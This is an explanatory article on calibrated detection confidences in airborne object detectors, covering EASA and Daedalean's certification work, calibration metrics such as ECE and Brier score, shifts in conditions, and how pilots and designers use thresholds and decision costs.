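# Calibrated detection confidences in aviation and how pilots and operators use them to decide what to trust

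## What an airborne detector reports and who uses it

An airborne object detector is a program that searches the images from an aircraft's camera for things that matter to the flight, such as other aircraft or a runway. It draws a box around each thing it finds and attaches a category and a number between 0 and 1, called the confidence. A detection is one box on one image, with its category and confidence. The confidence is a probability only if the detector is calibrated, which means that a share p of all detections with confidence p are correct.

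When an airborne detector puts a marker on the display, a pilot can turn away at once, look out of the window first, or carry on, and a confidence that is a good guide to the odds would help with that choice. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which develops the EU's common aviation safety rules, studied such detectors between July 2020 and May 2021 with Daedalean, a Swiss company that builds them. The public extract of their joint report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), reissued in January 2024, requires the confidences to be calibrated. It also suggests displaying them over the camera image or along the path of a tracked aircraft, and says the pilot's display should help with the question of "how much trust to put in the current output".

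### From one image to a list of tracks

The joint report's running example is Daedalean's visual traffic detection system, which detects fixed-wing aircraft, rotorcraft and drones. Pilots already have equipment for this, above all the Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), but TCAS detects only aircraft that carry a transponder. A camera can also detect aircraft that transmit no signal, such as some gliders. Radar can do the same. Military Aerospace's *Vigilant Aerospace tests FlightHorizon PILOT Detect-and-Avoid system* describes a system for drones that adds a small radar to detect aircraft without transponders. Daedalean's system is meant to supplement existing equipment such as TCAS, and the joint report rules out using it as a replacement.

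The forward-facing camera on the aircraft's nose takes 12-megapixel colour images, 4290 pixels wide and 2800 high. Conventional software, without machine learning, masks the parts of each image that show the aircraft itself, normalises the colour values and cuts the image into tiles of 512 by 512 pixels. Tiling is usually needed because the hardware has too little memory to process the whole image at once. Covering the full image without overlap takes nine tiles across and six down, 54 in all. A convolutional neural network, a type of network suited to images and here trained on labelled examples, then processes the tiles. For each tile it returns a set of boxes, which may well be empty. Each box has a top-left corner position, a width, a height, a category and a confidence.

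The boxes go to a tracker, which is again conventional software. It links detections from successive images into a track, a series that the system attributes to one object. If the current image gives no detection for a tracked aircraft, the tracker can extrapolate its position from earlier ones. The system sends out its list of current tracks at a fixed rate, such as once per second. Each entry contains an identifying number, the category, the time to collision in seconds, the relative position and size in metres, whether the position is measured or extrapolated, the "corresponding uncertainties", and a small picture of the target cut from the image. A separate status message reports the system's health.

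The list has no row for the confidence, unless the row for uncertainties is meant to cover it. The network assigns a confidence to one box on one image, but the cockpit receives a track built from many images, some of which may have contributed no box. Elsewhere in the same work, Cima and colleagues describe displaying track points "with their confidences", so the system must somehow carry the confidence over from the boxes to the track.

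### Which number is the confidence?

Internally, the network usually computes more than one number for each box. It divides a total of 1 among the possible object categories and a "no object" class. Cima and colleagues illustrate this with four made-up outputs. The last column of the table adds up the values for the four object classes.

| Output | Fixed-wing | Rotorcraft | Drone | Unknown | No object | Any object (sum) |
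|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The common rule is to report the class with the largest number as the category and that number as the confidence. Output 1 then becomes a fixed-wing aircraft with confidence 0.9, which is reasonable. In Output 3, fixed-wing and rotorcraft are tied at 0.45, so whichever the software picks, the detection has a confidence of 0.45 and looks unreliable. But the network assigned only 0.1 to there being nothing there. The low confidence reflects uncertainty about whether the object is an aeroplane or a helicopter, which a pilot on a collision course with it can work out later.

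An engineer could equally define the confidence as the sum over all object classes, in which case output 3 would have a confidence of 0.9. Cima and colleagues leave the choice to the requirements of the system that receives the output, which seems right. But a reader can't interpret a confidence of 0.45 without knowing whether it refers to "this is a fixed-wing aircraft" or "there is an aircraft here". A calibration test has to use the same statement, because a detector can be calibrated for one and badly miscalibrated for the other.

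### The threshold and the two kinds of error

The system discards every candidate whose confidence is below a set value, the detection threshold, because reporting every faint candidate would fill the display with false detections. With a threshold of 0.5, it keeps only output 1 in the table if confidence is defined as the largest number, but keeps outputs 1, 2 and 3 if confidence is defined as the sum. Outputs 2 and 3 are probably aircraft, and whether they appear on the display depends on a definition that the pilot never sees.

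A detector can make two kinds of error at any threshold. A false alarm is a detection where there is no object, and a miss is an object that gets no detection. As an invented example, suppose an image yields five candidates with confidences 0.92, 0.70, 0.55, 0.35 and 0.15, and the first, second and fourth are real aircraft.

- At a threshold of 0.5 the system reports three detections. The one at 0.55 is a false alarm, and the aircraft at 0.35 is a miss.
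- At 0.6 the false alarm is gone and the miss is still there.
- At 0.3 the system catches all three aircraft, and the false alarm is back.

No threshold classifies every candidate in this image correctly, because a false candidate has a higher confidence than a real aircraft. The false alarm at 0.55 is consistent with good calibration, since 45 of every 100 detections at that confidence should be wrong if the detector is calibrated.

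Some false alarms are one-off results of light and background, while others recur consistently. Cima and colleagues mention a detector that consistently mistook traffic cones for helicopters. They consider a miss possibly more serious than a false alarm, since it can end in a collision. A miss is also harder to notice than a false alarm on a display of confidences, because the display shows no box or confidence for an aircraft the detector missed.

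### A pilot or a flight computer

The joint report describes two operational concepts for the same system. Both assume daylight, good visibility, flight under visual rules and a height of at least 300 feet above the ground. In the first, "pilot advisory", the cockpit display shows the tracks together with the traffic data from TCAS, using different symbols so that the pilot can tell the two sources apart. The display can also show the cut-out pictures, to help the pilot find the other aircraft by eye and confirm that the track is correct. In the second, "full autonomy", the track list goes to a flight computer and no person is involved.

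In a paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization, EASA sorts AI systems into levels by their relationship with the human user. The advisory use belongs to Level 1, where AI helps a person gather information, analyze it or make decisions. The autonomous use belongs to Level 3, where automated operations may run with little or no real-time human intervention.

The same failure can be more serious when a flight computer relies on the detector than when a pilot does. Cima and colleagues rate failures on the usual aviation scale of minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic. If the system stops working without warning while another aircraft is on a collision course, they rate the failure hazardous when a pilot is on board to notice and catastrophic when a flight computer depends on the data. They rate misleading tracks the same way. If the system announces that it has stopped working,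 the failure is only minor for a crew, who can go back to looking out of the window. For an autonomous aircraft, an announced failure is minor if no other aircraft poses a threat and hazardous if one does.

The milder ratings for the advisory use depend on the assumption that the crew "do not reduce their alertness" to other traffic when they have the system. This is a strong assumption, because a pilot who has watched the display be right for a hundred hours may well look outside less. Showing a confidence of 0.95 beside each aircraft could strengthen that habit, or weaken it if low confidences are also visible and accurate. The hazard table is not enough to determine which effect would occur.

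Engineers decide how the flight computer uses the confidence. They write a rule, perhaps that a track below some value triggers no manoeuvre, and can test it on recorded flights before anyone relies on it. With a pilot, whether a manoeuvre follows depends on trust and reliance, which the engineers do not control. Trust is the pilot's belief about how far the system can be depended on. Reliance is what the pilot does with the output, whether that is acting on it, checking it or ignoring it.

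### Runways, drones and what is flying in 2026

Besides traffic, detectors can look for places to land. The first joint project of EASA and Daedalean used visual landing guidance as its example, and Aviation Week's *FAA, Daedalean Study Machine-Learning In Avionics* reports flight tests of such a system in research with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Bas Gouverneur, Daedalean's chief executive, told Scerri (2025), in *Inside Daedalean’s push to certify machine learning avionics for the eVTOL era*, that the company's version can detect a runway or the "H" of a helipad. A pilot on approach normally knows that there is a runway ahead, and needs to know whether the detector's box is in the right place. However, Cima and colleagues point out that numerical outputs such as box coordinates usually have no straightforward confidence.

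In surveillance by drone, the person reading the detections is likely to be an operator on the ground. Airbus (2026) announced in July that its U030 Flexrotor drone had started work with the European Maritime Safety Agency, including search and rescue and detecting illicit activity at sea. An operator watching open water for hours could use a detector that boxes each vessel and ranks the boxes by confidence. AIN's *Situational Intelligence Empowering Pilots, Enabling Uncrewed Flight* also describes a Daedalean system that watches for hostile drones from towers, rooftops or patrolling aircraft.

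No safety-critical detector based on machine learning seems to have a civil certificate yet, judging by public announcements up to early October 2026. The closest candidate is PilotEye, a traffic detector for small fixed-wing aircraft that Daedalean developed with the US manufacturer Avidyne. Avidyne applied to the FAA for its certificate in December 2021, according to Future Transport-News' *Behind the Scenes*. Warwick's *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* gave early 2025 as the expected date, but by the summer of 2025 the company was aiming for the end of that year. Late in 2025, AOPA's *Daedalean PilotEye* reported that the product had passed two of four audits and that the third had begun that summer. AIN's *AI and sensors set boost situational awareness* (2025) reported a separate application to EASA for Ailumina Vista, a sister product for helicopters.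 Destinus (2026), which makes drones for civil and military customers, completed its purchase of Daedalean in January and promised to continue the civil work alongside defence.

The company is only partly responsible for the delay. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (2025) found that the FAA and EASA were still developing different policies and verification methods. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, September 2026) described EASA as still moving toward requirements for particular domains.

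Detectors do fly without such certificates, in tests and outside civil aviation. Gouverneur told Scerri about a 70-nautical-mile circuit in a Bell OH-58 helicopter that used both traffic detection and optical landing guidance, and he said the company was very active in military markets that require no certification. NODAR, which makes stereo cameras, sells a collision warning system for low-flying aircraft as a reference design. Its cockpit overlay labels each object with a distance. A confidence has to share display space with other numbers like this, which a pilot might want more.

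### The argument in five steps

Cima and colleagues present their proposal as scattered requirements and display suggestions rather than as an argument. But for a displayed confidence to make flying safer, five things must be true, each building on the ones before.

1. **The confidence is calibrated.** Of a thousand detections at 0.9, about nine hundred are correct, and this holds in the conditions of the actual flight as well as on the test images.
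2. **It keeps its meaning through tracking.** If the cockpit shows 0.9 beside a track, then about nine in ten such tracks belong to real aircraft, although the tracker has combined many detections and may have extrapolated the latest point.
3. **The display conveys it.** The pilot can take in the difference between 0.6 and 0.9 in the second or two available, from a figure, a colour or some other sign.
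4. **The reader's reliance follows it.** The pilot acts more readily on the outputs with high confidence and checks the others. The aim is appropriate reliance, which means relying on the outputs that are right and not on those that are wrong.
5. **Decisions improve.** The pilot avoids more of the real conflicts, or makes fewer needless manoeuvres, than with the same display without confidences.

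A failure at any step from detector to display to pilot is enough to stop calibrated confidences from improving decisions. Even a perfectly calibrated detector is of little use if the display shows everything above 0.5 in a single colour. A pilot who reads every number correctly may still make the same decisions, because a sensible pilot looks out of the window for any reported aircraft, whether its confidence is 0.6 or 0.9.

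The joint report covers these steps unevenly. It discusses calibration in some detail, defining it and describing ways to correct poor calibration. The public version omits the section on how the network and the tracker work together, for confidentiality. The last three steps depend on human factors. These came up during the project, but Cima and colleagues declare them out of scope, so evidence on how pilots and operators respond to a confidence has to come from other studies.

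## What it means for a confidence to be calibrated

A network's output looks like a probability whether or not it is one. The network computes a raw score for each class. A formula called softmax then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives positive numbers that add up to 1. Raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 for fixed-wing, rotorcraft and no object give fixed-wing a confidence of 0.67. Doubling every score raises it to 0.87 but leaves the classes in the same order. The formula doesn't determine which confidence is better calibrated, so someone has to count how often the network is right to see which is closer.

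### The definition and the reliability diagram

In symbols, a detector is calibrated if, for every p between 0 and 1,

P(correct | confidence = p) = p

A detector is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence p, a detection with that confidence has probability p of being correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines perfect calibration this way and adds that no system achieves it in practice.

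*Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea of calibration to weather forecasting and reproduces a 1920 table of 123 rain forecasts, grouped by stated probability. Rain followed 8 (53%) of the 15 forecasts that gave a probability between 40 and 49%, so those forecasts were slightly too low.

Engineers test detectors in much the same way. Two detections rarely have the same confidence, so engineers sort them into bins, such as 0.8 to 0.9, and compute the average confidence and the share correct in each bin. A reliability diagram plots the share correct against the average confidence. A calibrated detector's points lie on the diagonal, and a point below it means the detector is overconfident in that range. As Guo and colleagues mention, the diagram doesn't show how many detections are in each bin, so a point based on a dozen detections looks like one based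 on thousands.

The calibration error, or ECE (for "expected calibration error"), condenses the diagram into one number:

ECE = sum over all bins of (detections in the bin ÷ all detections) × |share correct − average confidence|

Take an invented test with 1,000 detections at three levels of confidence.

| Confidence | Detections | Real | Share real | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
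| 0.9 | 200 | 150 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 300 | 180 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 500 | 100 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |

The ECE is low, at 0.03, but all of the error is in the group that a pilot would trust most. At a confidence of 0.9, the pilot should expect 20 false alarms among those 200 detections, but there are 50. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues also define a maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, which is 0.15 here. That seems more relevant in a cockpit, although it is sensitive to bins with very few detections.

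The ECE also depends on choices that make no difference to the pilot. A detection threshold of 0.5 keeps the 500 faint candidates off the display, and the ECE of the remaining detections is 0.06, twice that of the original 1,000 candidates. Adding 9,000 candidates at confidence 0.01, of which 90 are real, would lower the ECE over all 10,000 to 0.003. The choice of bins also changes the ECE. Suppose that 210 of the 300 detections at 0.6 were real, so that the detector was underconfident there. With separate bins, the ECE over the original 1,000 candidates would be 0.06. With one bin for everything above 0.5, the average confidence and the share real in that bin would both be 0.72, and the ECE would be 0.

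### What counts as correct

All of this depends on what counts as a correct prediction. For a detector, the category has to match and the predicted box has to overlap the true one well enough. Cima and colleagues use the same formula for calibration, but they count a prediction as correct when the "predicted confidence of the true class is > 0.5". This conflicts with an example on the same page of their report, where the network gives 0.3 to background, 0.3 to rotorcraft and 0.4 to fixed-wing, and the table lists fixed-wing as the predicted class. No class is above 0.5, so the prediction would count as wrong even if the object is a fixed-wing aircraft. For any detector, the share of correct predictions at a confidence of 0.4 would be 0.

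Guo and colleagues use the simpler rule that a prediction is correct when the predicted class is the true class. Silva Filho and colleagues give an example with the same three numbers, in which ten cases each have 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 for the three classes, and the class with 0.4 is the true one in four of them. These ten cases are perfectly calibrated under the simpler rule, but none of them is correct under the joint report's wording.

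The two rules agree whenever the top value is above 0.5, because only one class can exceed 0.5 and that class is the predicted one. The wording may be left over from the two-class case, where the top value is almost always above 0.5. It looks like a slip, since Cima and colleagues then explain that about 30% of predictions at 70% confidence should be wrong, which fits the usual definition. But a developer who coded the test literally would fail a good detector at every confidence of 0.5 or less, including the 0.4 and 0.45 in rows 2 and 3 of the earlier table of four outputs.

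With more than two classes there is also a choice of how much to calibrate. Silva Filho and colleagues distinguish three versions:

- **Confidence calibration** concerns only the top value, as in the definition by Guo and colleagues.
- **Classwise calibration** concerns each class on its own, so that 40% of all cases with 0.4 for rotorcraft are rotorcraft.
- **Multiclass calibration** concerns the whole list of values at once.

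A classifier can be calibrated for each class separately without its top value being calibrated. Silva Filho and colleagues construct 40 cases in which every class is calibrated on its own, yet the 20 cases with a top value of 0.4 are right only 7 times instead of the expected 8. The type of calibration matters for traffic detection if the displayed confidence is the sum over all object classes, because multiclass calibration guarantees that this sum is calibrated, while calibrating only the top value does not.

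### Calibrated and useless

In the 1,000-detection test, 430 candidates are real. A detector that gave every candidate a confidence of 0.43 would be perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0, but its confidences would not help anyone tell real aircraft from bits of cloud.

Such a detector cannot discriminate, meaning that it does not give higher confidences to real objects than to false ones. A detector can also discriminate well but be poorly calibrated. If the confidences in the test were 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97 instead of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, the order of the candidates would not change. An engineer could still find a threshold that separates the groups, but the numbers would be badly wrong as probabilities.

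Accuracy, the share of predictions that are right, is also distinct from calibration. Guo and colleagues compared a small network from 1998 with a much deeper one from 2016 on the same set of images. The deeper network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while the older network's confidence and accuracy nearly matched. *VOLTA* (2026) cites a 2021 comparison in which some newer architectures were both accurate and well calibrated, so this overconfidence is not common to all modern networks.

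The Brier score measures calibration and discrimination together. It is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a real object and 0 for a false one, and lower is better. Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, sets out how it splits into three parts, a result that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

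"Reliability" is a confusing name because a high value is bad. *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (2023) calls the first two terms miscalibration and discrimination ability, which are clearer labels.

- Miscalibration is the average squared gap between the confidence and the share correct at that confidence.
- Discrimination is the average squared distance between the share correct at each confidence and the overall share of real objects, called the base rate.
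- Uncertainty is b × (1 − b), where b is the base rate. It depends only on the mix of candidates and is the same for every detector tested on them.

For the 1,000 detections the parts are as follows.

| Detector | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As tested | 0.0045 | 0.0556 | 0.2451 | 0.1940 |
| With 0.9 corrected to 0.75 | 0 | 0.0556 | 0.2451 | 0.1895 |
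| Always 0.43 | 0 | 0 | 0.2451 | 0.2451 |

The miscalibrated detector has a far better Brier score than the calibrated one that always gives 0.43. Correcting its top group improves the score only slightly, because most of the detector's value comes from its ability to tell aircraft from clutter. This small improvement may understate how useful the correction is to a pilot, since the Brier score weighs errors in the 0.2 group as heavily as errors in the 0.9 group.

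Siegert calls a forecast useful if its discrimination exceeds its miscalibration, which means it scores better than always forecasting the base rate. In his artificial example, six situations are equally common, and the probability of the event rises from 0.05 in the first to 0.55 in the last, in steps of 0.1. The forecast is exactly right in the first five but gives 1 in the last. That one overconfident group raises its miscalibration to 0.034, above its discrimination of 0.029, so a constant forecast of 0.3 would score better. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, extended the separation of miscalibration from discrimination to forecasts with more than two possible outcomes, so it also works for a detector with several categories.

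### The same confidence among different candidates

Calibration depends on both the detector and the population of cases it is applied to. If the population changes, a calibrated detector can become badly miscalibrated even though its network is the same.

Suppose half of the 1,000 candidates in a test are real aircraft. The detector gives a confidence of 0.8 to 200 of the 500 real aircraft and to 50 of the 500 false candidates. Of these 250 detections, 80% are real, as a calibrated confidence of 0.8 requires. A real aircraft is four times as likely as a false candidate to get this confidence (40% against 10%). Statisticians call this factor the likelihood ratio.

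The same detector may be used somewhere with a lot of clutter and little traffic, where only one candidate in ten is real. Among 1,000 candidates there are then 100 aircraft and 900 false candidates. If both look the way they did in the test, the detector assigns a confidence of 0.8 to 40 aircraft and 90 false candidates. Of these 130 candidates, 40 are real, a fraction of about 0.31. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 9 by the likelihood ratio of 4 gives the same result, odds of 4 to 9, or a probability of 4/13.

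If a detector were trained on equal numbers of real and false targets, but met nine false targets for every real one in use, a marker labelled 0.8 would be more likely false than real. An engineer who knows the new ratio can correct for it by moving the threshold. According to Silva Filho and colleagues, when the ratio of positives to negatives changes from r in training to r′ in use, the cut-off for "more likely than not" moves from 0.5 to r/(r + r′). Here r is 1 and r′ is 1/9, so the cut-off becomes 0.9.

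The new mix is hard to know because it differs between a busy airfield and open sea, and a single flight can include both. Test sets are likely to contain a higher proportion of aircraft than ordinary flying does, since engineers need plenty of examples. If so, the displayed confidences are too high, which is dangerous because pilots may trust detections too much. The calculation also optimistically assumes that only the mix changes. In bad weather the aircraft and the clutter look different too, so the likelihood ratio is no longer 4.

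### Right on average and wrong in haze

A detector can be calibrated over a whole test set and miscalibrated in every condition within it. In an invented example, a detector makes 1,000 detections with confidence 0.8.

| Condition | Detections at 0.8 | Real | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 800 | 680 | 0.85 |
| Haze | 200 | 120 | 0.60 |
| All | 1,000 | 800 | 0.80 |

On a hazy afternoon, four in ten detections at 0.8 confidence are false for as long as the haze lasts. The reliability diagram for the whole set doesn't show this because it averages clear air and haze, which puts the point for 0.8 exactly on the diagonal.

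The performance guarantees in Cima and colleagues' approach hold on average over all the conditions in which the system may operate, and they want developers to check that the averages don't hide weaker performance in some of those conditions. They don't apply this point to confidences, but a calibration requirement that can be met by a test pooling all conditions would give almost no assurance about confidences in haze. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detectors under changed conditions, describes calibration as often worsening when conditions change, by amounts that can vary with the object's class, size and region of the image. For traffic detection, size is an obvious factor to check separately, because a distant aircraft covers few pixels.

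How much calibration worsens seems to depend on the detector. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on road scenes in clear daylight and tested them in fog, rain, snow and at night. The ECE of Faster R-CNN, an older two-stage detector, rose from 0.20 in clear weather to 0.28 in rain. The ECE of DETR, a transformer-based detector, rose from 0.44 to 0.58 at night. The three YOLO detectors stayed between 0.012 and 0.022 in all conditions and were slightly better calibrated in bad weather than in good.

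The YOLO result is not very reassuring. At night, the smallest of the three models lost 57.5% of its average precision, a standard measure of detection quality, while its ECE fell from 0.016 to 0.014. A system's confidences can remain accurate for the detections it makes while it misses far more objects. Dilution could also explain the low ECE if the tests included many candidates with confidences near zero, as in the example with 9,000 extra candidates. Breaking the results down by confidence, with detections above 0.5 reported separately, would show whether it does.

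A confidence threshold that meets a target on average can also miss it in particular conditions. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, set a limit of 20% missed objects for a YOLO detector on road images and chose a confidence threshold to meet it. With one threshold for all weather, the detector missed 25.1% of objects in fog. Separate thresholds for fog, rain, snow and sand kept the miss rate between 18.8% and 19.4% in each condition. However, separate thresholds require the system to identify the weather, and their attempts to do this from the camera image failed to isolate fog. Meeting the limit can also produce many false alarms. On a second set of images, it led to between 43 and 117 per image at night.

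A developer can always divide conditions more finely. Haze with the sun behind the aircraft, for example, is different from haze with the sun ahead. But each finer group has fewer test detections, so the developer has to settle on a list. It is sensible to choose conditions that last for a good part of a flight and that a pilot or a sensor can recognise.

### Confidence intervals and the two kinds of uncertainty

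A detection confidence is easy to confuse with a confidence interval, and a traffic display could well contain both. It might give the distance to a track as 1,200 metres, plus or minus 150, at a 95% confidence level. This means that, over many measurements, 95% of the intervals the method produces contain the true distance. As Cima and colleagues point out, people commonly misread the level as the probability that the true value lies in this particular interval. On the usual (frequentist) reading, the true distance is fixed and is either in the interval or outside it.

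The confidence measures how likely it is that an aircraft is there, and the interval measures how precisely its distance is known. A detection with confidence 0.99 and a very wide distance interval is almost certainly an aircraft, but its distance is highly uncertain. If the confidence is 0.5 and the interval is narrow, there may be nothing there, but the distance is well known if there is an aircraft.

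Confidence intervals also help to check calibration. In the test above, 150 of the 200 detections at 0.9 were real. A simple 95% interval for the true share runs from about 0.69 to 0.81, so bad luck is unlikely to explain the gap from 0.9. If there had been only 20 detections, 15 of them real, the interval would run from about 0.56 to 0.94, and the detector might be calibrated. Silva Filho and colleagues describe intervals of this kind for reliability diagrams but caution that they rest on unrealistic assumptions.

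Uncertainty about a detection has two sources. One is noise, called aleatory uncertainty. Cima and colleagues show a helicopter that covers a single pixel in a 12-megapixel image, and no amount of training will enable a network to tell from that pixel whether it is a helicopter or a bird. The other is lack of knowledge, called epistemic uncertainty. A network trained on few hazy images may do badly in haze even when the image contains enough information, and more hazy images would help.

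Correcting the confidences removes only part of the second kind. Silva Filho and colleagues give an example with ten cases and three classes, where the model's Brier score, summed over the classes, is 0.71. Perfect calibration would remove 0.19 of that, and the best possible model would remove 0.26, leaving 0.45 that is noise. The difference of 0.07 arises because the model gives identical values to two kinds of case that a better model would tell apart. The same is true of clear air and haze in the earlier example, where both sets of detections have a confidence of 0.8 but a better detector would give 0.85 to one and 0.6 to the other.

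The two sources also behave differently over time. Cima and colleagues argue that an error caused by a quirk of one image may be gone in the next, whereas a network working in conditions poorly covered by its training tends to make several errors in a row. A pilot cannot tell from a displayed confidence of 0.6 which of these is happening. The confidence may be meaningless for images quite unlike the training data, and Cima and colleagues accept a network's estimate of its own uncertainty only on the assumption that a separate check has ruled out such images.

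## Why aviation asks for calibrated confidences

A detector's confidences need to be calibrated only if someone uses them as probabilities. For some purposes, real aircraft only need to get higher confidences than clutter. An airborne detector has four main users with different needs: the designer who sets the detection threshold, the tracker, the safety analyst, and the pilot or operator who has to act.

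### The designer

The designer wants to know how many false alarms each threshold will let through and how many real aircraft it will discard. If the confidences are calibrated, adding them up gives the answer. In an invented example, 100 hours of flight produce 1,000 candidates, counting each object once. About 180 of the 200 candidates with a confidence of 0.9 should be real, along with about 60 of the 100 at 0.6, 60 of the 200 at 0.3 and 25 of the 500 at 0.05.

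| Threshold | Detections reported | Expected false alarms | False alarms per hour | Real aircraft discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 200 | 20 | 0.2 | 145 |
| 0.45 | 300 | 60 | 0.6 | 85 |
| 0.15 | 500 | 200 | 2.0 | 25 |

The designer can produce this table without checking which candidates were real, but its accuracy depends on how well the confidences are calibrated. Suppose the detector is overconfident, and only 75% of the candidates at 0.9 and 30% of those at 0.6 are real. A threshold of 0.45 then gives 120 false alarms instead of the predicted 60, or one every 50 minutes instead of one every 100.

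A designer with labelled recordings can do without calibration by counting the errors at each threshold. This gives the true rates directly and depends only on the order of the confidences. But the count applies only to that version of the network. Retraining can stretch or squeeze the confidences, as doubling the raw scores did in the softmax example, and then a threshold of 0.45 lets through a different set of candidates. Recalibrating after each retraining would keep the meaning of the threshold stable, but a confidence calibrated on one mix of traffic and clutter is wrong for another. Adding up confidences also can't account for aircraft that produced no candidate.

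### The tracker

A tracker must weigh each detection as evidence. Cima and colleagues want developers to analyze calibration carefully, especially when a filter, the part of a tracker that combines measurements over time, will use the confidences. A confidence of 0.9 means odds of nine to one that the object is real. If only three in four such detections are real, the true odds are three to one, and the tracker gives the detection three times the weight it should. It may then maintain a false track or discount a contradictory measurement from another sensor.

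Probabilities let a tracker weigh a camera detection against a radar echo, because they put the two sensors on a common scale. A score that only ranks camera detections against each other doesn't do this. But some trackers only count how many detections pass the threshold, and for those a well-ordered score is enough.

### The safety analyst

A safety analyst has to show that failures are rare enough given the harm they can do. EASA explains in Issue 2 of its concept paper on machine learning that, for conventional avionics, analysts usually assign random failure rates only to hardware and rely on a disciplined development process to keep errors out of the software. This approach doesn't work for a neural network, which gets some images wrong however carefully its developers worked. Where the safety assessment needs numbers, EASA therefore expects performance measures that give a "conservative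 estimation" of how often each type of failure will occur.

Overconfidence leads designers to underestimate false alarms, and underconfidence leads them to underestimate misses, so neither is clearly the conservative error. In the example above, a threshold of 0.15 discards 500 candidates with a confidence of 0.05, and the designer expects to lose 25 real aircraft. If 10% of those candidates are real, the system loses 50. An engineer who lowered every confidence to guard against false alarms would make the estimate of misses worse.

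The analyst can avoid the problem by fixing the threshold and counting errors on labelled data. A score that ranks detections well is enough for this. EASA suggests a method of this kind, which estimates the error in service as the error measured during development plus an allowance for the drop in performance on new data. EASA cautions that errors calculated this way are averages.

Calibration matters to the analyst once the system itself uses the confidence in flight. EASA expects that some applications will estimate the uncertainty of their own outputs and that these estimates could feed monitoring functions, which would then count towards the safety case. If a monitor withdraws tracks when their confidence falls below 0.7, the analyst needs to know how often the remaining tracks are wrong, and can't infer this from the confidences unless they are calibrated.

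Neither method can establish very small probabilities without a very large test. If a test of n independent detections contains no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n at a 95% confidence level. Showing an error rate below 1 in 10,000 would therefore take about 30,000 independent detections without an error, and successive images of the same aircraft are far from independent. EASA acknowledges in a footnote that relating probabilities in machine learning to safety analyses is challenging and needs further investigation.

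### The pilot or operator

The case for calibration is strongest for the person who must act, because the right action depends on the probability as well as on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let N be the cost of a needless action and I the cost of ignoring a real object. If the probability that the object is real is p, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × N and ignoring it has an expected cost of p × I. Acting is the better choice when

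p × I > (1 − p) × N

which rearranges to

p > N / (N + I)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs.

| Cost of ignoring a real aircraft, relative to a needless action | Act when p is above |
|---|---|
| Equal | 0.5 |
| 4 times | 0.2 |
| 20 times | 0.048 |
| 100 times | 0.0099 |

If ignoring a real aircraft is 20 times as bad as looking up needlessly, looking is the better choice whenever the calibrated confidence is above 1/21, or about 0.05. A detection at 0.3 is probably false, but it is still worth a look. If a needless look counts as a loss of 1, ignoring the detection has an expected loss of 0.3 × 20 = 6, and looking has an expected loss of 0.7 × 1 = 0.7.

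An understated confidence can reverse this decision. Suppose the detector gives a confidence of 0.03 to a group of candidates, 30% of which are real. A pilot who follows the rule will compare 0.03 with 0.048 and ignore them all, for an expected loss of 6 each instead of 0.7. This can happen even if the detector ranks the candidates perfectly, because the rule compares each confidence with a fixed threshold, not with other confidences.

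An error in confidence changes this decision only if it crosses the threshold. If the detector gives 0.9 where 0.75 would be right, the pilot should look either way. Calibration therefore matters most for this decision around 0.05, but the pilot may never see detections in that range, because a detection threshold of 0.5 removes everything below it. Under the rule, a threshold of 0.5 would be right only if a missed aircraft were no worse than a needless look. One reason for high thresholds is that false alarms add up over a flight and may lead the pilot to ignore the display. The rule leaves this out because it applies to each detection separately.

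Higher confidences matter when the pilot has more than two choices. Suppose the pilot can carry on, look out first or turn at once. The invented penalties are 1 for looking, 40 for a needless turn and 200 for failing to avoid a real aircraft. In this example, a pilot who looks out fails to find one real aircraft in five. The expected penalties are then as follows.

- **Carry on:** 200p
- **Look out first:** 1 + 0.2 × 200p, or 1 + 40p
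- **Turn at once:** 40 × (1 − p)

Looking is better than carrying on when p is above 1/160, or about 0.006, and turning is better than looking when p is above 39/80, or about 0.49. Overconfidence can now do damage too. If the display shows 0.6 but only 30% of such detections are real, the pilot turns, with an expected loss of 28, compared with 13 for looking first.

Pilots don't do these calculations in flight, but an airline could do them in advance, using rough estimates of the harm from each choice, and write a procedure such as looking out for anything displayed and turning at once only above 0.5. The harm also varies in ways that a camera can't measure. A needless turn is more dangerous near other traffic or close to the ground, and looking out is more disruptive when the pilot is busy with an approach. With calibrated confidences, the detector provides the probability and the pilot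 or operator judges the harm. If the scores only rank detections by likelihood, the designer has to fix one cut-off in advance, based on one assumed level of harm for each choice.

Pilots might learn from experience what an uncalibrated confidence means if the distortion were stable and they regularly found out which detections were real. But they are likely to get poor feedback on low-confidence detections, because a pilot who ignores one usually never learns what it was.

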